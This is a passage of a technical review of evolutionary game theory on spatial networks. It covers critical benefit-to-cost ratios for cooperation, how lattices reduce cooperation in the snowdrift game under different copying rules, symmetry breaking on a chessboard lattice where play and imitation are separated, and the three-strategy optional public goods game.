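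Rare migration alone does not rule out cooperation. Allen and his co-authors model islands of players in which anyone can fill an empty site anywhere, but with a small weight m for sites on other islands. For nine islands of 18 players under death-birth updating, their formula gives a critical ratio that falls to 21.25 as m goes to zero. In this model, a player from a cooperating island competes directly with the residents of another island for an empty site, and its chances depend on the payoff it earned on its own island. This competition is the difference that matters, although the islands are also all linked to one another rather than arranged in a lattice. Moawad and her co-authors point out that cooperation can also evolve if groups with more cooperators grow larger and send out more migrants, a possibility their model excludes.

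### Where the cooperators start

A lone cooperator faces the same critical ratio wherever it starts, and so do several cooperators placed at random. A particular arrangement of several cooperators can do better or worse. For death-birth updating, Chen and his co-authors derived the critical ratio for any arrangement, and it needs only counts of neighbours. For n cooperators it can be written as

(b/c)* = [kn(N − n) − E] / [n(N − n) − E − M/k].

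Here E is the number of links between a cooperator and a defector. M is the sum, over all players, of each player's number of cooperating neighbours times its number of defecting neighbours. If the denominator is zero or negative, no benefit is large enough.

On the 3 × 3 torus with four neighbours the arrangement matters a great deal:

| Cooperators at the start | Critical b/c |
|---|---|
| one, anywhere | 28 |
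| two neighbours | 20 |
| two that are not neighbours | 48 |
| three in a row | 14.7 |
| three on a diagonal | none |

Three cooperators in a row all help one another, because the edges of the torus are joined. Three on the diagonal have no cooperating neighbours, while each of the six defectors has two. Adding cooperators can therefore make it impossible for selection to favour cooperation where it previously could. Adding them can also have the opposite effect. In one network that Chen and colleagues constructed, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation from a lone cooperator, but a certain arrangement of several has a critical ratio of 42.

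A network of N players has 2^N arrangements, and they leave open whether there is a fast way to find the best one. On a large lattice the search would gain little, because the formula always gives a ratio above k, and they prove that it exceeds k by at most k(2k + 1)/(√(N − 1) − 2k) once N is greater than 4k² + 1. On a 100 × 100 lattice with four neighbours, every arrangement has a critical ratio between 4 and 4.39.

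### How weak the selection has to be

All these conditions describe the limit as β goes to zero while N stays fixed. The effect of payoffs on ρ_C, relative to 1/N, grows roughly as βN, so the approximation is safe only if β is well below 1/N, which is 0.01 on a 10 × 10 lattice and 0.0001 on a 100 × 100 lattice. The threshold itself is more robust. In simulations of irregular networks with 100 players, Allen and his co-authors found that it remained accurate when cooperation cost 2.5 per cent of fitness.

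Cox and Durrett (2018), in *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, worked out what happens as N grows and selection weakens together. Their theorems are for tori of three or more dimensions. The outcome depends on how the time selection needs to have an effect, about 1/β, compares with two other times. An ancestral walk takes on the order of L² steps to spread over a torus of side L, and two walks from random sites take on the order of N = L^d steps to meet, where d is the number of dimensions.

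| Strength of selection | What happens as N grows | In a 100 × 100 × 100 torus |
|---|---|---|
| β much larger than N^(−2/d) | selection acts before ancestry spreads over the torus, and strategies advance through space as on an infinite lattice | β far above 0.0001 |
| β between N^(−2/d) and 1/N | ancestry spreads everywhere first, and the torus behaves like a well-mixed population playing a modified game | β between 0.000001 and 0.0001 |
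| β much smaller than 1/N | chance makes the torus uniform before selection has an effect | β far below 0.000001 |

For the donation game under death-birth updating, the upper two rows lead to the same winner. In *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, Durrett (2014) proved that the dividing line for cooperation to win on infinite lattices of three or more dimensions is b/c > k, with k replaced by the effective number of neighbours where ties differ. He called this selection "small" to distinguish it from "weak" selection of order 1/N. The rule that pair approximation produced in 2006 for a lone cooperator's chances is therefore also a theorem about takeover on these lattices.

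For coordination games such as the stag hunt, the winner can depend on the strength of selection. In the middle row of the table, the winner depends on whether cooperators start above or below the unstable share that divides the modified game's two stable states. In the top row, the initial share does not matter as long as both strategies start scattered over the torus. Cooperators win if the unstable share is below one half, and defectors win if it is above.

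Where the modified game has a stable mixture, Cox and Durrett prove for the top row that if β shrinks as L^(−2α), with α between 0 and 1, the mixture lasts at least exp(γL^(d(1 − α))) steps for some positive constant γ. The guaranteed lifetime is shorter when selection is weaker. In three dimensions with α = 1/2, for example, the exponent grows as L^1.5 rather than L³.

The argument fails on the square lattice, which has only two dimensions. On an infinite lattice with three or more dimensions, two random walks may never meet, so without selection a population can keep a mixture of strategies forever. The proofs treat selection as a slow drift among such mixtures. In two dimensions any two walks eventually meet, and without selection the lattice separates into ever larger uniform areas, so the lasting mixtures that the proofs rely on do not exist.

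The middle row of the table also nearly disappears, because N^(−2/d) equals 1/N when d = 2. By a standard result, the meeting time from random sites on a two-dimensional torus is of order N ln N. Ancestry takes of order N steps to spread, so the two times differ only by a factor of order ln N. The exact condition for a lone cooperator still holds, because its proof covers any finite network in which every site has the same number of neighbours, but the theorems about stronger selection do not carry over.

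### What can be solved exactly in 2026

According to the October 2026 review by Wang and his co-authors, researchers have applied the method based on meeting times to arbitrary networks and starting arrangements, to networks with several layers or with links that change over time, and to several other rules of imitation. The update rule fixes the form of the condition, and the game determines which meeting times appear in it. In the donation game and the ordinary public goods game, payoffs are linear in the strategies, so the meeting times of pairs of walkers suffice. More complicated payoffs can require the meeting times of three or more walkers.

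The exact condition is a short formula on a torus, but on an irregular network it requires solving a system of equations with one unknown for each pair of players. Wang and his co-authors say that a laptop runs out of memory at about 1,000 players, and that the largest population solved in the literature has about 5,000. The same laptop can simulate a 400 × 400 lattice. For selection of ordinary strength, the time needed for exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of players, and the calculation is feasible only for special structures such as a star, in which all players are linked to one central player. Simulation is therefore still needed to study the long-lived mixtures on square lattices at moderate noise.

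## The snowdrift game: a lattice that leaves fewer cooperators than no lattice

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game leaves some cooperators in a large well-mixed population, so a lattice can end up with fewer.

### Two drivers and one shovel's worth of work

Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth b to each of them. Clearing the road takes effort c, which they split if both shovel.

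| | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|
| C | b − c/2 | b − c |
| D | b | 0 |

If b is larger than c, the best reply to someone who shovels is to stay in the car, and the best reply to someone who stays in the car is to shovel. If c is between b and 2b, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) gives yeast as a possible example of the snowdrift game. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme that releases food outside the cell, where other cells can eat it too. A cell among non-producers may still do better by making the enzyme than by starving.

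Dividing all payoffs by the reward b − c/2 leaves a single parameter, the cost ratio s = c/(2b − c). The reward is then 1, the temptation T is 1 + s, the sucker's payoff S is 1 − s and mutual defection pays 0. In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, the difference between the two average payoffs is

f_C − f_D = 1 − s − x.

Cooperators therefore increase when their share is below 1 − s and decrease when it is above. If the cost of shovelling is half the benefit of getting home, s is 1/3 and two thirds of the population cooperate. Everyone then earns 1 − s², which is less than the 1 they would earn if all cooperated, so the game is still a dilemma.

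### Fewer cooperators than 1 − s

In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in this game. They used square lattices with four or eight neighbours, triangular ones with three and hexagonal ones with six. Under the copying rule described on EvoLudo, when a site is updated, only neighbours that earned more than its occupant can take it over, each with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. In a large well-mixed population this rule gives the replicator equation, so any departure from 1 − s on the lattice comes from restricting interactions to neighbours.

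The lattice held more cooperators than a well-mixed population at very small s, fewer at moderate s, and none at high s. Doebeli and Hauert report that this result does not depend on the neighbourhood size or the update rule. Later work has narrowed that claim.

Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, measured the shares for eight neighbours, with players revising one at a time:

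| Cost ratio s | Cooperators on the lattice | Cooperators in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | nearly all | 90 to 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.68 | fewer than 1 − s, often by more than 10 percentage points | 32 to 90% |
| 0.68 to 0.78 | falling steeply to none | 22 to 32% |
| above 0.78 | none | up to 22% |

### A front that grows branches

When each player has eight neighbours, cooperators advance along a straight front with defectors if s is below 5/6. At s = 0.6, where a well-mixed population has 40 per cent cooperators, a cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and 0.4 from each defecting one, while a defector earns 1.6 from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from other defectors. A cooperator at the front has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns 6.2. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.8. In general,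 the cooperator earns 8 − 3s and the defector earns 3 + 3s.

But players revise one at a time, so the front doesn't stay straight. Suppose that one defector on the front switches, and then the defector in front of it does too. The bottom row below is the edge of a large block of cooperators:

```
D 0.0   D 1.6   D 1.6   D 1.6   D 0.0
D 0.0   D 3.2   C 3.8   D 3.2   D 0.0
D 4.8   D 8.0   C 5.6   D 8.0   D 4.8
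C 6.2   C 6.8   C 6.8   C 6.8   C 6.2
```

The cooperator at the tip earns 3.8, mostly from defectors, and the three defectors ahead of it earn 1.6 each. They may copy it, which lengthens the branch. The defectors in the two corners between the branch and the block exploit five cooperators each and earn 8.0, more than any cooperator they touch. They can take over the branch at its base or break into the block, which no defector could do while the front was straight. The tip has a 33 per cent chance of defecting when it compares payoffs with one of these two, while a defector ahead of the tip has a 17 per cent chance of cooperating when it compares payoffs with the tip.

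In the prisoner's dilemma such a branch cannot grow. The cooperator at the tip earns at most 1, because it has one cooperating neighbour and gains nothing, or loses, against defectors. The defector ahead earns the temptation payoff, which is above 1. Cooperators in this game advance only where several of them support one another, which keeps their clusters compact. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator gains from defecting neighbours, so it can advance alone into places where defectors can then exploit the cooperators from several sides. EvoLudo describes the result at high s as a skeleton of cooperators.

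At low s the gaps fill in. A cooperator one site ahead of a straight front earns 8 − 5s, and the defectors on either side of it earn 4 + 4s. Below s = 4/9 the cooperator earns more, so those defectors tend to become cooperators too.

### Invasion by one cluster or by many

Fu and colleagues placed a small square of cooperators in the middle of a lattice of defectors and simulated its spread. When s was below about 0.35, the cooperators expanded as a single connected cluster with specks of defectors inside. Between 0.35 and 0.7, they broke up into many small branching clusters. At s = 0.7, most clusters consisted of one or two cooperators.

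In the donation game, cooperators also expanded as one cluster when the cost was low and broke up when it exceeded about 6 per cent of the benefit, but the pieces stayed compact. Near the extinction threshold, at a cost of about 15 per cent of the benefit, a cluster needed about 60 members to survive. The size of the initial square therefore mattered a great deal in the donation game, whereas it made no difference in the snowdrift game.

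This happens because a lone cooperator in the snowdrift game earns 8(1 − s) from its eight defecting neighbours, while each of them earns 1 + s from it. The cooperator therefore earns more than each neighbour does from it when s is below 7/9, or about 0.78, the value at which cooperators died out in the simulations.

Two adjacent cooperators earn 8 − 7s each, and a defector that touches both earns 2 + 2s. Above s = 2/3 the defector earns more, so pairs tend to shrink back to single cooperators, which convert a neighbour and form a pair again. This may explain why the share of cooperators begins to fall more steeply at about s = 0.68.

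With four neighbours, a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors beside it when s is above 3/5. But two adjacent cooperators each earn more than any defector beside them up to s = 3/4, because no defector touches both. The extinction threshold therefore need not be 3/5.

Fu and colleagues also found that cooperators in the donation game always had at least three times as many links to one another as to defectors. In the snowdrift game, most of their links were to defectors once s exceeded about 0.32. Fu and colleagues call this negative assortment, but the count alone does not show that cooperators meet one another less often than they would by chance, because most of a cooperator's partners are also defectors in a well-mixed population with 40 per cent cooperators.

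*Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) compares a lattice with a well-mixed population, using a version of the game for groups of five in which one cooperator is enough to produce the whole benefit. A well-mixed population would have had 50 per cent cooperators, while the lattice had about a third. The number of cooperators per group varied less than it would if groups formed at random from the same population. Cooperators were therefore spread more evenly than by chance, as expected if each does best among defectors.

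### How much depends on the copying rule

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated a 41 × 41 grid of games covering the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. They used several copying rules on lattices where each player had four, six or eight neighbours. For comparison, they ran the same games on random networks in which all players had the same number of neighbours.

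When players copied in proportion to the payoff difference, as in Hauert and Doebeli's model, the lattice reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game. It did so most with six or eight neighbours, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours of one another. With four neighbours, the lattice gave nearly the same results as the random network, so most of the effect in that case came from having few partners.

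When players copied their best neighbour, lattices with six or eight neighbours increased cooperation in much of the snowdrift region. According to the review by Roca and colleagues, along Hauert and Doebeli's line of games with eight neighbours, the lattice stopped helping cooperators at s of about 0.15 under proportional copying and about 0.7 under copying the best. The worked example of a front suggests why the two rules differ. If every defector on a straight front switches in the same step, the front stays straight and no branch forms, so defectors never get a corner from which to exploit five cooperators.

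This result has been used to reject Hauert and Doebeli's explanation. The argument is that if the payoffs of the snowdrift game prevented compact clusters, the behaviour of clusters should change abruptly at S = 0, where the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, yet nothing in the payoffs changes abruptly there. The update rule does explain why earlier studies disagreed, but the branching mechanism doesn't need an abrupt change. The cooperator at the tip of a branch earns 1 + 7S and the defector ahead earns T, so a branch can grow only if S exceeds (T − 1)/7. Above that threshold, the chance of copying the tip rises gradually from zero.

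They argue that clustering makes the share of cooperators higher in players' neighbourhoods than in the whole population. In the snowdrift game, they reason, the local share settles near 1 − s, so the overall share must be lower. This cannot be true of the average player, because each cooperator belongs to exactly eight neighbourhoods, which makes the average local share equal to the overall share. The explanation could hold for players at the edges of clusters, where copying changes strategies. Hauert's group counts are evidence against it in the one case above, where the loss was large and cooperators were spread out.

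The lattice's effect also depends on the strength of selection, β. With pairwise comparison at β = 10, Roca and colleagues found results close to those for proportional copying. As they lowered β to 1 and then 0.1, the results on the lattice came to resemble those for a well-mixed population.

For very weak selection, they quote a result by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak for large random networks with k neighbours each. The population behaves as if it were well mixed, but with S raised by an amount Δ and T lowered by the same amount. In the snowdrift game, cooperators then settle at 1 − s + Δ, where

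pairwise comparison: Δ = (1 − 2s)/(k − 2);

death-birth: Δ = (k + 3(1 − 2s))/((k + 3)(k − 2)).

At s = 0.7, cooperators make up 30 per cent of a well-mixed population. When each player has eight neighbours, they make up 23 per cent under pairwise comparison and 40 per cent under death-birth updating. Δ is negative under pairwise comparison whenever s is above one half, and positive under death-birth updating for every s below 1.

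Hauert found a similar contrast at ordinary selection strength. The loss of cooperators was large under proportional copying, smaller under birth-death updating, and almost absent under death-birth updating. In the group game where the lattice cut cooperators from a half to a third under proportional copying, the other two rules raised them well above a half. These findings limit Doebeli and Hauert's earlier statement that the result holds across update rules.

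The pattern changes again when players choose the best reply to their neighbours instead of copying others. *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* studies this rule on a square lattice, and Roca and colleagues describe its results as opposite to Hauert and Doebeli's, with gains and losses at opposite ends of the range of s. With eight neighbours, the best reply is to cooperate if fewer than 8(1 − s) of them cooperate. A defector surrounded by defectors therefore always does better by switching, so all-D is no longer absorbing.

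Morita (2015), in *Evolutionary game on networks with high clustering coefficient*, compared four update rules in the snowdrift game and concluded that general claims that lattices enhance cooperation are misleading. The loss of cooperators on a lattice may also depend on every site being occupied by a player who never moves. Sicardi, Fort and colleagues (2008), in *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation*, found that random empty sites and movement can suppress the effects that inhibit cooperators in this game.

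### Does the loss disappear on a larger lattice?

These simulations used lattices of moderate size. Roca and colleagues had 10,000 players in every run, Hauert used a 100 × 100 torus for the main comparisons, and Fu and colleagues used 125 × 125 and 200 × 200 lattices. An earlier survey by Hauert stopped after 48 steps on a 51 × 51 lattice to keep the finite size from affecting the results. Roca and colleagues object that lattices of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle, and that only simulating larger lattices can show how finite size affects the results.

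Chance extinction cannot explain the loss in Fu and colleagues' runs. Under their rule, players never copy a neighbour who earned less. The last cooperator has only defectors as neighbours, and when s is below 7/9 it earns more than any of them, so it never switches. The last defector never switches either, because it earns 8 + 8s and its neighbours earn 8 − s. If players revise one at a time, neither strategy can die out on a torus of any size. The earlier argument that a finite population must become uniform does not apply here, because it assumed that players sometimes copy a neighbour who did worse.

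The level of cooperation does not seem to depend on the edges of the lattice either. In the invasion runs, the number of cooperators grew with the square of time, as expected for a front that moves outward at constant speed. The local mixture of cooperators and defectors behind the front settled while the front was still moving, before the cooperators could have reached the border. The pair approximation, which assumes an infinite population, also puts the fraction of cooperators below 1 − s over most of the range, although it wrongly predicts that they never die out.

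Cooperators also seem to disappear at high s on the infinite lattice. Fu and colleagues compare this to the extinction of an infection in the contact process, and cite earlier studies of pairwise comparison on square lattices in which the extinction of cooperators followed directed percolation. They did not measure the power laws for their own copying rule.

A lone cooperator with k defecting neighbours earns more than they do if s is below (k − 1)/(k + 1), a limit that rises with k. In a well-mixed population of N players, k is N − 1, so the limit is 0.98 with 100 players and approaches 1 as the population grows. On a lattice with eight neighbours per site, the limit is 7/9 whatever the lattice size, because a cooperator collects from at most eight defectors.

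## Playing with some neighbours and copying others: bursts of defection

On nearly all the lattices so far, players copy the same neighbours they play with. In the second half of their 2025 paper, Hauert and Szabó study the opposite extreme, a lattice on which nobody copies a partner. Each player X plays the donation game with the four nearest sites (P) and compares its payoff with that of one of the four diagonal sites (M, for model), using the pairwise comparison rule:

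```
M  P  M
P  X  P
M  P  M
```

On a chessboard, a diagonal step stays on the same colour and a step to a nearest site changes it. If the side L of the torus is even, the lattice therefore splits into a white half and a black half, each with N/2 players who play only with the other colour and copy only their own. A strategy can take over one half but not the other, so there are four absorbing states instead of two: CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the white half's strategy and the second is the black half's.

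Players only help the other colour, so giving or withholding help never changes a direct competitor's score. This removes the spiteful defectors that survive on the ordinary lattice when cooperating raises a player's own score. At r = −0.04, for example, a lone defector still scores 4, but its four competitors now keep their full 4.16. Hauert and Szabó found that defectors cannot persist here at any negative r.

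### Cheap cooperation makes the halves unequal

Hauert and Szabó set the noise K to 0.5 and ran lattices of more than 1,000 sites on a side for at least 100,000 steps.

| Cost-to-benefit ratio r | Outcome on a large lattice |
|---|---|
| above 0.0406 | cooperators die out in both halves |
| 0.0074 to 0.0406 | both strategies persist, with equal shares of cooperators in the two halves |
| 0.0018 to 0.0074 | both strategies persist, but one half has more cooperators |
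| 0 to 0.0018 | the lattice usually ends in CD or DC, occasionally in DD |

Near the upper threshold, the extinction of cooperators follows directed percolation, as on the ordinary lattice. When the cost is below 0.74 per cent of the benefit, the two halves of the lattice cooperate at different rates, although the rules treat them identically. The split appears roughly when the shares of cooperators in the two halves add up to more than one. Chance and the starting pattern decide which half cooperates more. Players in the less cooperative half earn more on average because they receive more help than they give.

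This pattern also occurs in antiferromagnets, materials in which the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms tend to point in opposite directions. When the material is hot, each moment points up or down almost at random. Below a critical temperature, the moments on one colour of the chessboard point mostly up and those on the other mostly down. The material settles into one of these two arrangements, although nothing in it favours either. On the game lattice, cooperating and defecting correspond to up and down, and lowering the cost acts like cooling.

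The difference between the two shares of cooperators grows as (0.0074 − r)^(1/8), the same law that magnetisation follows in the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet. Because the exponent is so small, the difference appears very abruptly. Moving ten times closer to the threshold reduces the difference by only 25 per cent, whereas the same move towards the extinction threshold reduces the share of cooperators by 74 per cent.

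A large lattice takes a long time to settle into one of the two arrangements. If both halves start with the same share of cooperators, some areas become CD and others DC, and the width of these areas grows as the square root of time. The overall share of cooperators differs between the halves only when the areas become about as wide as the lattice, which takes four times as long at L = 1,200 as at L = 600. In a short run on a large lattice, the halves would therefore look equal overall even though they differ within nearly every area. Hauert and Szabó avoided the delay by giving one half more cooperators at the start.

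The split also needs a moderate amount of noise. At r = 0.005 it occurs only in an intermediate range of K. On either side of that range the halves are equal, and cooperators die out when K is very low or very high.

Approximations predict this behaviour only roughly. The four-site approximation reproduces the sequence of regimes. However, it puts the extinction of cooperators at 0.0893, more than twice the simulated value, and the split at 0.0223, three times the simulated value.

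### How a burst runs

Hauert and Szabó (2024), in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species*, had found the same regimes in a model of two species on separate square lattices facing each other. Players interact with the five closest members of the other species and compete with members of their own. At K = 0.1, cooperators die out above r = 0.0228, close to the threshold of 0.0211 on the ordinary lattice. The two species' levels of cooperation become unequal below r = 0.0022, and the lattices enter an absorbing state below r = 0.0004.

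In both models, areas of uniform strategies displace one another in a cycle. The payoffs along a straight border between two areas on the chessboard show why:

| Areas that meet | Who advances | Lead in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CC and CD | CD, because black defectors outscore black cooperators | 4r |
| CD and DD | DD, because white defectors outscore white cooperators | 4r |
| DD and CC | CC, because cooperators at the border have three cooperating partners and defectors one | 2 − 4r |
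| CD and DC | defectors of both colours, which leaves DD in between | 2 + 4r |

In the first two rows, competing players have the same number of cooperating partners, so their payoffs differ only by the cooperators' cost, 4r. At r = 0.0018 this difference is 0.0072, compared with nearly 2 in the lower rows.

Hauert and Szabó followed one burst in the two-species model, inside a 240 × 240 window of a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice at r = 0.0006. Most of the window was a CD area. Small islands of CC and DD kept forming along its border with a DC area, wandered about and usually vanished. Then one island of DD became large enough to spread through the CD area, until it ran into a small island of CC, which spread rapidly through the defectors. CD and DC areas in turn invaded the cooperators, and the window slowly returned to its original state.

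Hauert and Szabó describe a critical size that an island of DD must exceed to expand. A calculation for the chessboard lattice suggests how large it is. Inside a CD area every black player defects, so white defectors are ahead of white cooperators by exactly 4r wherever they stand. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a constant payoff gap under pairwise comparison acts like a fixed relative fitness, here exp(4r/K). The chance that an island with k white defectors escapes extinction is then

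1 − exp(−4rk/K),

as long as the area around it is large and stays uniform. At r = 0.0018 and K = 0.5 this is 1.4 per cent for a single defector, 51 per cent for 50 and 94 per cent for 200. There is no sharp critical size, but the island needs about K/(4r), or 69, defectors to have a good chance. Halving the cost doubles that number, which fits the finding that bursts become larger and rarer as r falls.

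Lowering the cost of cooperation thus makes the lattice less stable. In the two-species model, fluctuations in the share of cooperators grow without limit as r falls to the lower threshold, with an exponent of 1.33 that no theory yet explains.

### When a burst is as large as the lattice

Hauert and Szabó show two runs on the chessboard lattice at r = 0.0018 with L = 1,000. In both, cooperators started out 5 percentage points more common in one half than in the other. In one run, cooperators soon died out in one half and then declined in the other, leaving all-D. In the other run, the cooperators' shares in the two halves swung widely before the lattice ended in CD.

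They also ran a 2,000 × 2,000 lattice. Cooperation repeatedly crashed in the more cooperative half, rose in the other half after a delay, and then recovered in the first. A burst can clear only part of a lattice this large, and cooperators from elsewhere recolonise the cleared area. Three runs are too few to estimate the chance of absorption at either size, but the contrast is what one would expect if absorption requires a burst about as wide as the lattice. To measure the largest fluctuations, Hauert and Szabó used a 4,000 × 4,000 lattice for more than 50 million steps.

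Small lattices are also absorbed at higher costs. On the ordinary lattice, cooperators in small populations risk dying out mainly near the upper threshold, where they are rare. Here they can also disappear from one or both halves of the lattice when cooperation costs least and they hold about half of all sites.

### Which of the four ends is likely

Once one half is uniform, every player in the other half has the same number of cooperating partners, either none or four. The only remaining difference in payoff is the cost 4r. A cooperator that looks at a defector copies it with probability

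1/(1 + exp(−4r/K)) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.0144)) ≈ 0.504

at r = 0.0018 and K = 0.5, and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 0.496. Hauert and Szabó call this a slightly biased coin toss and conclude that random drift decides the second half. Each strategy's chance of taking it over would then be close to its share when the first half became uniform.

An exact formula shows that this holds only if the second half is small or has almost no defectors left. *On a Voter Model with Context-Dependent Opinion Adoption* (2023) derives it for any network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, as on the diagonal links here. Applied to this lattice, the chance that k defectors among n players take over is

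(1 − q^k)/(1 − q^n), with q = exp(−4r/K).

The small bias acts at every copying event, so its effects add up. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) gives the general rule that selection outweighs drift once a population is larger than about the inverse of the bias. At r = 0.0018, this threshold is about 69 players per half, or a 12 × 12 lattice.

| Second half when the first becomes uniform | Share of defectors in it | Chance that defectors take it over |
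|---|---|---|
| 25 defectors among 50 players (L = 10) | 50% | 59% |
| 10 among 500,000 (L = 1,000) | 0.002% | 13% |
| 50 among 500,000 | 0.01% | 51% |
| 500 among 500,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

On the 1,000 × 1,000 lattice, the run in which cooperators disappeared early from one half was thus almost certain to end in all-D, unless the other half had almost no defectors left. Hauert and Szabó argue that DC is more likely than DD after defectors have taken the first half, because cooperators are probably in the majority in the second, but a majority isn't enough to make DC more likely on a lattice of this size.

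Yet they found that the lattice usually ends in CD or DC. Two of their observations help to reconcile this with the formula. In the two-species model, remaining islands of CC usually invade a large area of DD before DD can cover the lattice. In the four-site approximation at K = 0.1 and r = 0.0001, the swings bring the fractions of cooperators in one half and defectors in the other both below one in a million. On a lattice with 500,000 players per half, each group would then average less than one player, so both halves could become uniform at almost the same time.

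All-cooperation is the least likely outcome. The first half to become uniform more often ends up all defectors, since a few isolated cooperators are easier to eliminate than a few isolated defectors. If it ends up all cooperators, the second half probably has more defectors than cooperators, and the remaining bias favours the defectors. With 1,000 defectors among the 5,000 players of the second half on a 100 × 100 lattice, cooperators would take it over in fewer than one in a million runs. Small lattices can reach all four outcomes. If the noise were unlimited and cooperators made up 50% of each half at the start, each outcome would have a one in four chance.

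### Separate networks under weak selection

In 2007, theorists had already asked what happens when players compete with some neighbours and play with others, in the limit where payoffs barely matter. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, gave each player h partners on an interaction network and g competitors on a replacement network, with l players belonging to both groups. Under death-birth updating, selection favours a lone cooperator in a large population if

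b/c > hg/l.

The argument for the rule b/c > k carries over, except that only neighbours on the replacement network tend to share a strategy, because strategies spread along its links. A cooperator competing for an empty site has on average l/g more cooperating partners than a defector competing for the same site. It gains b·l/g from them and loses hc by cooperating, so cooperation is favoured when b/c > hg/l. If the networks are identical, h, g and l all equal k and the condition is again b/c > k. With four partners and four competitors, the critical ratio is 4 when all four partners are also competitors, 8 when two are and 16 when only one is. If the networks do not overlap, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

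Ohtsuki and his co-authors conclude that cooperation is always harder to evolve when the networks differ. They checked the formula with 15 million runs per setting on random networks, and population size again affected the results. Where the formula gives a critical ratio of 12, their simulations gave about 15 with 100 players and 12.5 with 500.

Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak extended the result to other update rules in *Evolutionary graph theory*. If a player's own strategy also competes for its site, the critical ratio becomes h(g + 2)/l. Birth-death updating still never favours cooperators. Without overlap, the population behaves as if it were well mixed under all three rules. In the snowdrift game, removing the overlap can help cooperators. Under birth-death updating, a network lowers their share when b/c is below 3/2, and removing the overlap restores it to the well-mixed level.

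Hauert and Szabó's lattice has no overlap, so this theory predicts no advantage for cooperators there. The exact formula gives the same result at any strength of selection. A lone cooperator among defectors can take over only its own half of the lattice, where each cooperator loses 4r and gains nothing. On a 10 × 10 lattice at r = 0.0018 and K = 0.5, it succeeds with probability 1.4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without selection. Cooperators nevertheless survive in large numbers up to r = 0.0406 if they are common at the start, because clusters of the two colours that occupy the same area support each other. Such clusters do not hold together under weak selection.

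Partial overlap can increase cooperation when selection is strong. In *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, Wu and Wang (2007) let players on a 200 × 200 lattice play with the four nearest sites but copy any of the eight surrounding ones, at K = 0.1. Cooperation was markedly higher than when players copied only the nearest four, and at low costs defectors died out. Under the weak-selection formula for death-birth updating, the same change would double the critical ratio, from 4 to 8.

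Wu and Wang attribute the disagreement to the strength of selection and the details of the copying rule. The earlier example of a 2 × 2 block with one newcomer suggests a more specific reason. If players can copy diagonally, the defector beside the newcomer compares its two units of benefit with the best-placed cooperator's three, and probably starts cooperating. Copying from further away helped cooperators less, and when players could copy anyone on the lattice and revised one at a time, cooperators died out at any positive cost.

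Two other studies found that separating the players one plays with from those one copies harms cooperators, but to very different degrees. In the game where players can help by any amount, Ifti and colleagues reported that investment collapsed once the radii for playing and for copying differed by about 0.5. In *Cooperation in Networks Where the Learning Environment Differs from the Interaction Environment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used random networks with four partners per player and replaced a growing fraction of each player's models (the players it copies) with outsiders. Replacing 20 per cent of them reduced cooperation only a little, and cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma died out only at a much larger mismatch.

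## Three strategies on a small lattice: when chance removes the defectors

If a lattice has only cooperators and defectors, the extinction of one leaves only the other. With three strategies, two remain after the first extinction, and which of them takes over depends on which strategy died out. On a small lattice, random fluctuations can determine which strategy that is, and defectors may die out first.

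### A game that players can decline

In the optional public goods game, some players are loners (L), who stay out of the game and live on a fixed income. Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, studied it on square lattices of 400 to 2,000 sites on a side. A player and its four nearest neighbours form a group of five. Cooperators pay 1 each into the common pool, a synergy factor F multiplies it, and only those who take part share it. With n_C cooperators and n_D defectors in the group, the payoffs are

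cooperator: F·n_C/(n_C + n_D) − 1;

defector: F·n_C/(n_C + n_D);

loner: 1.

A cooperator or defector with no partners also gets 1.

At F = 2.02, four cooperators and a defector share 8.08, so the defector earns 1.62 and each cooperator earns 0.62 after contributing 1. Defectors in a group of only defectors earn 0, less than a loner. Cooperators in a group without defectors earn 1.02, slightly more than a loner. Defectors therefore displace cooperators, loners displace defectors and cooperators displace loners, as in rock-paper-scissors. Cooperators can displace loners only if F is above 2.

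| Strategy that dies out | What follows at F = 2.02 | What follows at F = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| defectors | cooperators displace loners: all-C | all-C |
| cooperators | loners displace defectors: all-L | all-L |
| loners | defectors displace cooperators: all-D | cooperators and defectors coexist |

The last row changes because cooperators can survive without loners once F exceeds 4.526. Szabó and Hauert found that only loners survive when F is below 2, all three strategies coexist between 2 and 4.6005, and loners die out above that. Over most of the middle range, cooperators survive only because loners displace defectors. These thresholds are for pairwise comparison at K = 0.1, with an extra cost of 0.1 for changing strategy. Hauert and Szabó (2003) found in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* that loners disappear at about F = 2.7 under proportional copying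 with a loner income of 0.8.

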